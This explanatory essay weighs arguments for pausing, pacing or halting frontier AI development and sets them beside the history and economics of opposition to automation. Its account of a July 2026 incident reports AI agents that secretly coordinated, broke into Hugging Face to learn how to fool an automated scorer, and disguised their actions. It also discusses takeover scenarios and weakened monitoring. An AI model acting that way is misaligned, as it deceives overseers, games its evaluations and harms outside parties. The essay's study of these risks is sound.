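# Pausing or slowing AI development, and how that differs from opposing automation or technology

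## What does it mean to pause or slow AI?

Pausing AI development means temporarily stopping work to make the most capable AI systems more capable, while people keep using existing systems. The best-known call for a pause is a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to hold off their largest training projects for six months. Since then, some campaigners have called for a ban with no end date, while the heads of several leading companies have talked of slowing down without stopping, which they call pacing.

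Arguments about pausing or slowing AI often confuse three positions. People who want to halt AI development fear an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or the loss of human control over the future. Opponents of automation object to machines and software taking over work that people do for a living. Opponents of technology in general believe that modern technology as a whole does more harm than good, or that people no longer control it.

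### How developers make a frontier model, and how people use it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers don't write its behaviour line by line, but start with a set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automated process runs data through them, measures the error in the output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Today's models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI might escape human control. Nobody can tell with certainty from the weights how a model will act in situations unlike its training, so developers discover much of what it can do after they have made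 it.

After training, people use the model to answer questions, write code or operate other software, a stage engineers call inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning the amount of calculation and the specialised chips that supply it. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them running at full speed would reach that limit in about twelve days. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit.

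Most proposals restrict training, or the research behind it, but not everyday use. New capabilities come mainly from training, and people who fear an uncontrollable system usually worry more about the next model than the current one, which people have at least some experience with. Training is also easier to monitor, because the largest runs need thousands of expensive chips that very few organisations can afford, whereas finished models have hundreds of millions of users, too many to monitor. A limit that spares use is also less disruptive, because companies keep their revenue and the public keeps its tools.

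Training and use are harder to separate than this suggests. The same chips do both, so an enforcer has to determine which one is happening. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research on algorithms. AI systems also now do part of the work of building their successors, which makes one kind of use part of development. One suggestion in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would keep AI developers from using the newest model in their research while still letting a chemist use it.

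### Two open letters

Anyone proposing to pause or slow AI has to decide what to restrict, for how long, who enforces the restriction and what ends it. The Future of Life Institute has published two appeals that differ greatly on these points.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be voluntary, verifiable by outsiders and joined by every key developer. If labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs", nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation,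 and people may have signed for any of these reasons. It expressed no hostility to technology, and its closing paragraph looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has.

In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause would not affect products already on the market, and that training compute could serve as a stand-in for how powerful a model is. The proposal's weak point was how the pause would end. The letter set a minimum length of six months, but the institute conceded that the regulation and oversight it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause's purpose required a condition for ending it as well as a minimum length.

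The appeal drew 31,810 signatures and wide press coverage. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered it in its first days. The institute pointed to effects elsewhere, with UNESCO urging governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI and an advocacy group asking the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But no pause followed, and companies went on to train far stronger models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to show researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

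In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The statement set no date or compute threshold and named no enforcer. It also didn't specify how to tell when scientists had reached consensus, or who would judge it.

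The statement's preamble refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch press release, which the institute re-posted the following March, instead refers to "most" cognitive tasks, a bar that a system might clear years earlier. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said in the release that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could be lifted, but until somebody meets both conditions, it would work exactly as a ban does.

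Over 50,000 people signed the statement within the first weeks, and the institute's own pages list later totals of 71,390 and 134,015, probably from different months. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the statement had no detail on how a moratorium would work, and others answered that agreement on the goal gives people a reason to work out the detail. Scher and colleagues worked out some, proposing a halt, led by the United States and China, that might last decades. By September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence.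 In *Statement*, the institute's director, Aguirre (2026), welcomed their talk of pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions too.

### From no pause to a permanent ban

In September 2023, between the two appeals, researchers and activists debated pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about human extinction. They all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) sorted their views into five positions. The table compares these positions on the four features and adds a sixth, pacing, a term that caught on later.

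| Position | What it restricts | How long | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Pacing | The speed at which frontier models improve | While safeguards lag behind capabilities | Companies with outside auditors, or governments | Proposals differ |
| Simple pause | Training of larger models | Six months or somewhat more | The companies themselves | A date |
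| Surgical pause | The same, just before dangerous AI arrives | Almost as long as the lead over rivals | The leading company, alone or with others | Rivals catching up |
| Regulatory pause | New frontier models | As long as it takes to set up a regulator | Governments | A working system of approval |
| Total stop | All frontier development | Decades, if it holds | Governments, with pressure on countries that stay out | No fixed point |

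The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for it. Alexander thought the pause was a compromise, and that people had signed the letter to show support for something else. He wrote that six months might change nothing, because companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers could use the built-up capacity, known as an overhang, to make one sudden jump when it ended. Rivals who had ignored the pause would also be closer behind.

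Supporters of a surgical pause want to time it so that it helps alignment research most. This research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and it goes faster when researchers have advanced models to experiment on. Supporters therefore favour waiting until just before systems become dangerous, then pausing for nearly as long as the lead over competitors. Alexander reckoned that if China were two years behind, the pause should last 1.9999 years. But nobody may recognise that point when they reach it, or know how large the lead is.

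David Manheim, a policy researcher, preferred a regulatory pause. He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine frontier models for signs of danger, such as an ability to hack computers or copy themselves. Development would stop until the agency existed and then resume case by case. Alexander expected such an agency to refuse far too much, as he thinks drug regulators do, but found that acceptable if the alternative is the end of the world. The agency would fail if an AI system could deceive its examiners or do harm during the examination, and people who expect that tend to favour a total stop. Even a total stop has a limit, because training keeps getting cheaper and at some point ordinary computers would be enough.

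Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against any pause. She thought alignment was going fairly well and expected a pause to push work into secret labs and less careful countries.

Manheim thought the participants differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. The list supports his view, since a person's place on it depends largely on how hard they think alignment is and how much they would trust a safety test. He was also surprised to meet people who wanted to go back to the time before GPT-4 for safety reasons, rather than because of jobs or copyright.

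One position may turn into another once someone acts on it. Matthew Barnett, another participant, warned that temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. The 2025 statement does not fit neatly into any of the five categories. It covers less than a total stop, because companies could keep building AI tools for particular problems in medicine or energy, but it could last longer than any of the pauses. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, with no exit condition (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

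### Pacing

The word "pacing" spread in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Amodei took up the term in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

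It is unclear how much slower that would be. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) wrote, "No one knows what that means", and distinguished three methods. A government could limit the inputs, mainly the compute used to improve AI. It could set safety standards that a company must meet before going further. Or it could cap the amount of progress allowed in a given period, whatever the inputs. Each method has weaknesses, and Leicht would combine all three.

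A limit on how companies use their compute can either slow AI development or pause it, depending on where the government sets the limit. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their compute to serving outside customers, for example 70 per cent, plus perhaps 25 per cent to safety research that they publish. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. If the customers' share were raised to 100 per cent, nothing would remain for training, which would effectively be a pause.

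People who favour slowing AI differ widely on how much to slow it and for how long. Ball, who had criticised the 2025 statement, signed the employees' letter. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he explained that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown that would leave progress "much faster than even today's rate". Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The forecaster Lifland replied the next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate with China.

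## Why do some people want AI development halted?

Most people who want AI development halted rely on the same argument, which has four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control them.
2. If people lose control of a highly capable system, they may not be able to undo the damage.
3. Researchers and governments can turn extra time into safety.
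4. Competition stops developers from taking that time unless somebody makes them.

They conclude that governments, or companies acting together, should halt or slow frontier development. This conclusion depends on all four premises. If control kept pace with capability, developers could continue as they are. If people could recover from any failure, they could learn from accidents, as they did with cars and aircraft. If extra time didn't make AI safer, a halt would only postpone the disaster. And if developers would stop on their own at the right time, nobody would need a law or a treaty. Even someone who accepts all four premises might oppose a halt because of what people would lose by waiting.

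### Is control keeping up?

The main reason to expect capabilities to pull further ahead is that AI systems now do part of AI research. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI is working to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. By September 2026 the company had announced an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In February, Ball's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), had predicted that each leading lab's workforce would soon grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

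Full recursive self-improvement would remove a delay that has so far helped with safety. Policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that human work has put months between one model and the next. Researchers have used those months to find out what the new model can do and to design tests and safeguards for it. Hammond thinks researchers are already falling behind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not measure how well the newest models work alone on tasks longer than about 13 hours.

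Some people building these systems agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios quotes both). They know the systems better than outsiders do, but any percentages they give are personal judgements rather than measurements.

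The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the labs are warning about something they can't build. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, that larger language models won't be enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a trope from the 1960s that lets people skip the technical details. But the lack of a known method is weak reassurance, because developers had none for today's abilities either.

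Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more specific doubt. They helped to test whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, can do open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. According to the team's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the agents had some promising ideas but dropped them on poor evidence, gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and OpenAI released a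 much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, soon afterwards.

The test matters because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI takes over 95 per cent of the work, research goes about 17 times as fast, and at 99 per cent about 50 times. So an explosion in capabilities depends on how much of the work AI cannot take over, and nobody has a good figure for that.

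### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were behind it, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them worked together on the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers wanted to learn more about the automated scorer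 so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that they wanted the answers to their test, but they already had a way to get those, she wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to help the group, and in about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing.

OpenAI failed for a long time to notice that the agents were cooperating. According to Mowshowitz, models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and the company found out only after the break-in.

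Cotra called the incident far more severe than any earlier public case of misaligned AI. Six months before, the typical case was a single agent cheating on its own test. She fears that after another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within about six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled how it developed AI. To her, the incident "feels like" more than halfway to an AI takeover, though this is an impression rather than an estimate from data.

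Sceptics have reason to be cautious about this. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the breach also served as a product demonstration. It used the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings that are also advertising, but rejected the idea that OpenAI had staged the attack. Neither point explains away METR's finding, since nobody had asked the agents to cooperate in secret or to deceive the scorer.

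### Yudkowsky and Soares: stop outright

The best-known case for stopping AI development outright is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. The institute also produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

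Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers don't choose a model's goals directly, so a trained system may pursue something that merely correlated with high scores during training. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection rewarded could hardly have predicted that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be at least as strange, and few strange goals require humans to stay alive. Even if the system didn't hate anyone, it would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to prevent them from switching it off or building a rival.

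Engineers normally make things safe by watching early versions fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think that won't work for superintelligence, because researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. Their methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to do so, and if they don't, nobody will be left to fix the mistake. They compare this with space probes, which engineers mostly can't repair after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares consider alignment research far too immature for such a test, so they want a worldwide treaty against building superintelligence, backed by military force if a country defies it.

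The case for a halt depends heavily on how different the first dangerous system will be from the ones before it. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can correct errors along the way, and what they learn should mostly carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that however small the steps are, one of them takes the system from being unable to overpower humanity to being able to, and researchers can't practice that step in advance. Recursive self-improvement would also make the steps larger. The July incident provides some evidence for each side. The agents pursued a high score instead of their assigned task, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but they did so early and clumsily enough for people to find out.

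### The case for moderate caution

Others who take the danger seriously expect good results from much less effort. Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", although he admits that moderate prudence requires many organisations to act together. As OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he has since described agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and warned that people could lose control of them if nobody acts. Mowshowitz replies that Ball is picturing a milder kind of superintelligence, and that moderate prudence won't be nearly enough if superintelligence turns out to be stronger.

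In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes what moderate caution might require. He compares current frontier models to aircraft, which society wants even though they can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could make these dangers worse. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Amodei accepts that later systems may be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules, but he would wait for clearer evidence before writing them because rules written too early often miss the real risks.

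This approach works only if the evidence arrives before an irreversible failure, and Cotra doubts that it will. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from human investigators, but she thinks later agents could be better at hiding what they did.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both cases. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that people will therefore lose control of it.

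Part of their argument is that the rest of society would have time to adapt even if the labs moved very fast. They think the benefits and risks of AI come mostly from its use, which spreads slowly because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A system can do great harm only if it gets access to important things, and organisations usually give access to systems that have already proved themselves on less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs would add protection. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. They don't think governments should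 restrict people's freedom based on probability estimates that vary "often by orders of magnitude".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, so recursive self-improvement doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. Ordinary security measures might contain a weak system indefinitely, but the project doubts they would stop one smarter than the people who designed them. It compares the problem to that of intelligence agencies, which use good passwords but also have to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy.

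The AI Futures Project pointed out that forecasts of nuclear war vary widely, as do forecasts of speculative AI risks. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk as real enough to plan for. More broadly, the project argues that being very unsure whether something is dangerous isn't a reason to act as if it were safe.

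The July incident weakens the argument about access. OpenAI hadn't given its agents permission to enter Hugging Face's computers or to communicate with each other, but they did both during testing, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch bad behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is an engineering problem, which better isolation would have prevented.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI systems must not control critical infrastructure and that a rapid, secret jump in capabilities could be catastrophic. They also expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed within a year, when an unreleased OpenAI model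 proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Axios reported.

Narayanan still expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research, which he considers good because it keeps them in control. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he wrote that this could change if AI systems improved themselves with no people involved. He thinks such a closed loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute used. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI systems are close to improving themselves this way.

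### What would people do with the time?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project want the path to superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay would make AI safer only if people used it, and supporters have several kinds of research in mind:

- Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, so that they could detect deception even when its behaviour looks fine.
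- Work on chain-of-thought monitoring aims to keep the reasoning that a model writes out before answering honest and readable, so that people can check it for bad intentions.
- Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to judge work that they couldn't do themselves, often with the help of other AI systems.
- The science of generalisation tries to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. This is the problem at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.
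- Control research looks for ways to contain and watch a system so that it can't do serious damage even if it is misaligned.

Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents jointly endorsed all of these, so the research is hardly in dispute. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would also use powerful AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and would prepare society for biological attacks. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 per cent, and says his estimate changes from day to day.

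Other work would go into institutions. Thomas wants well-funded outside auditors who have had plenty of practice before the most dangerous models arrive. The July investigation shows that this is far off. Three people had six days at OpenAI, but METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including which parts of training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew another lesson, that oversight should cover the systems companies use internally, because a rule that applies only before public release can miss them. Her centre summarised her view in *Helen Toner* (2026).

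Narayanan and Kapoor question how much time restrictions can gain. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), they argue that rivals and freely downloadable models catch up with the most advanced models within months. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their argument is mainly about keeping dangerous tools away from criminals and hostile states. It is a strong argument against one company or country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a joint halt in which the rivals stop too.

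### Why don't developers stop unasked?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that slowing down would probably be good if the world could manage it. But he wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that without a coordinated global slowdown, development continues "at breakneck speed". Hammond says the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer to slow down together but none wants to do it alone. Governments can face the same problem. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

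The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects the comparison. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the danger had become so great that it would be rational for a lab to stop alone, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. OpenAI did pause some of its frontier development after the July incident, so competition doesn't always prevent a lab from stopping unprompted.

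Narayanan and Kapoor think such races are an old problem with a known solution. Steamboat operators and meatpackers also cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate AI the same way, industry by industry, according to how people use it. But their examples support the claim that companies often need outside pressure before they put safety first.

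## What do opponents of automation object to?

Opponents of automation object to machines putting people out of work, and to the loss of income, bargaining power and standing that comes with it. Safety testing wouldn't resolve these objections, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants could replace just as many people. Opponents usually ask for a say in how employers use machines, a share of the gains, or protection for people who lose their jobs.

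### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers smashed machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Many of these Luddites earned their living on machines, though "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology.

Most Luddites in Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties were framework knitters, whose trade had used stocking frames for two centuries. They broke the frames of owners who paid below the customary rate, hired workers who hadn't served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings sewn together from cut cloth. They generally left alone the frames of employers who kept to the trade's customs. Yorkshire Luddites did object to new machines. Croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, destroyed gig mills and shearing frames that did the same work with far fewer people. Crowds in Lancashire attacked factories that used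 steam-powered looms.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called attacks like those in the Midlands "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters were poorly paid, had no strike funds, and worked in scattered villages, mostly on frames rented from their employers. Breaking the frames stopped production and kept anyone else from taking over the work. Workers in other trades attacked whatever their employers would miss most. In 1802 Wiltshire shearmen burned hayricks and barns, cut down trees and destroyed loads of cloth.

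The Luddites wanted minimum wages, lower prices and limits on unapprenticed labour, but they had few legal ways to pursue these demands. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, Parliament had repealed many of the laws regulating wages and apprenticeships and prohibiting certain labour-saving machines, and in 1799 it had banned trade unions and collective bargaining. In 1812 the framework knitters asked Parliament to regulate their trade, and a bill passed the Commons but failed in the Lords.

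The government responded mainly with force. It sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, despite a speech by Lord Byron in the Luddites' defence. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

Hobsbawm wrote partly to defend the early labour movement against historians who thought it blind and pointless, but his examples are hard to explain as hatred of machines. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 destroyed large spinning jennies that only a factory could use and spared those with 24 spindles or fewer. Coal miners rioted often but did not oppose new techniques as long as the coal cutters kept their position. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against machines in 1675, against people wearing printed calico in 1719 and against cheap immigrant labour in 1736,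 each time to protect their livelihood. The economist Robert Skidelsky took a different view in Project Syndicate (2014). He wrote that the Luddites blamed machines for a misfortune that historians trace to rising prices and falling wages. His account fits the Yorkshire croppers better than the Midlands knitters, although the croppers were right that shearing frames would replace them.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

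In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. The unrest, known as the Swing riots after another imaginary leader, Captain Swing, spread to 45 counties. Labourers threshed by hand through the winter, separating grain from its husks, and the work provided up to half their income in that season. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses data on 9,674 parishes to test whether threshing machines caused the riots in rural England around 1830. There were other possible causes, including a poor harvest and the loss of common land. Caprettini and Voth located the machines from old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, and the riots from court records and press reports. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a known machine, compared with 13.6 per cent in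 parishes without one.

Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or some other local condition might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where machines went but had no other connection with unrest, and chose soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, though before 1830 they had been no calmer than the rest. Using this method, Caprettini and Voth estimated that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

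That figure is probably too high, since the average parish had about 0.3 riots. The records also miss most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher had advertised one. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work, and it was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because they couldn't use the soil method for them.

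### How automation can lower wages

Threshing machines created few new jobs for the men they replaced, since horses could power them and women and boys could operate them. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, uses a model to explain why that matters.

The model treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. An employer gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply. Total wages equal the value of the economy's output multiplied by the share that goes to labour for the tasks people still do. Automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers labour's share (displacement). It also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity gain). Separately, new kinds of work may appear that people do better than machines, as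 programming did after the computer, and these raise labour's share again.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year and pays 600 of it in wages. Employers then buy machines that cost 95 a year to do work that had cost 100 in wages. The employers save 5, and the workers lose 100. If the saving lets the economy produce 5 more, output rises to 1,005, but labour's share falls from 60 per cent to about 50, and total wages fall to roughly 502. Some of the replaced workers find other jobs, but they compete with the people already doing them and push pay down. Without new tasks for workers, output would have to reach 1,200 before total wages returned to 600. If new tasks brought labour's share back to 60 per cent, total wages would be 603, slightly more than before.

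A mediocre machine can hurt workers more than an excellent one. If both replace workers who cost 100, an excellent machine that costs 20 saves 80, which leaves much more to spend on other things and the people who make them than a mediocre machine would. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" technologies.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated these effects for the United States. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two nearly cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year while new tasks added only 0.35 per cent. Nobody can directly observe tasks moving between people and machines across a whole economy, so they inferred these numbers from changes in labour's share of income in each industry. Other causes of a falling labour share, such as weaker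 unions, could have affected the estimates.

### What has AI done to jobs so far?

The most discussed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a paper first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of American firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in June 2026.

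There was no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have risen from 100 to 110 instead of falling to 89. That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

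This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose their positions than others, and base pay hardly changed. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found the declines in occupations where people hand whole tasks to the AI. Employment held steady or grew where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

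The link to AI is weaker than it first appears. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by about 18 percentage points. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for the share of people with degrees in each occupation, the gap fell to about 9 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. A general slump in graduate hiring could therefore explain part of it. But AI is especially good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove some of AI's real effect. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers call the patterns descriptive and add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than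 in national surveys.

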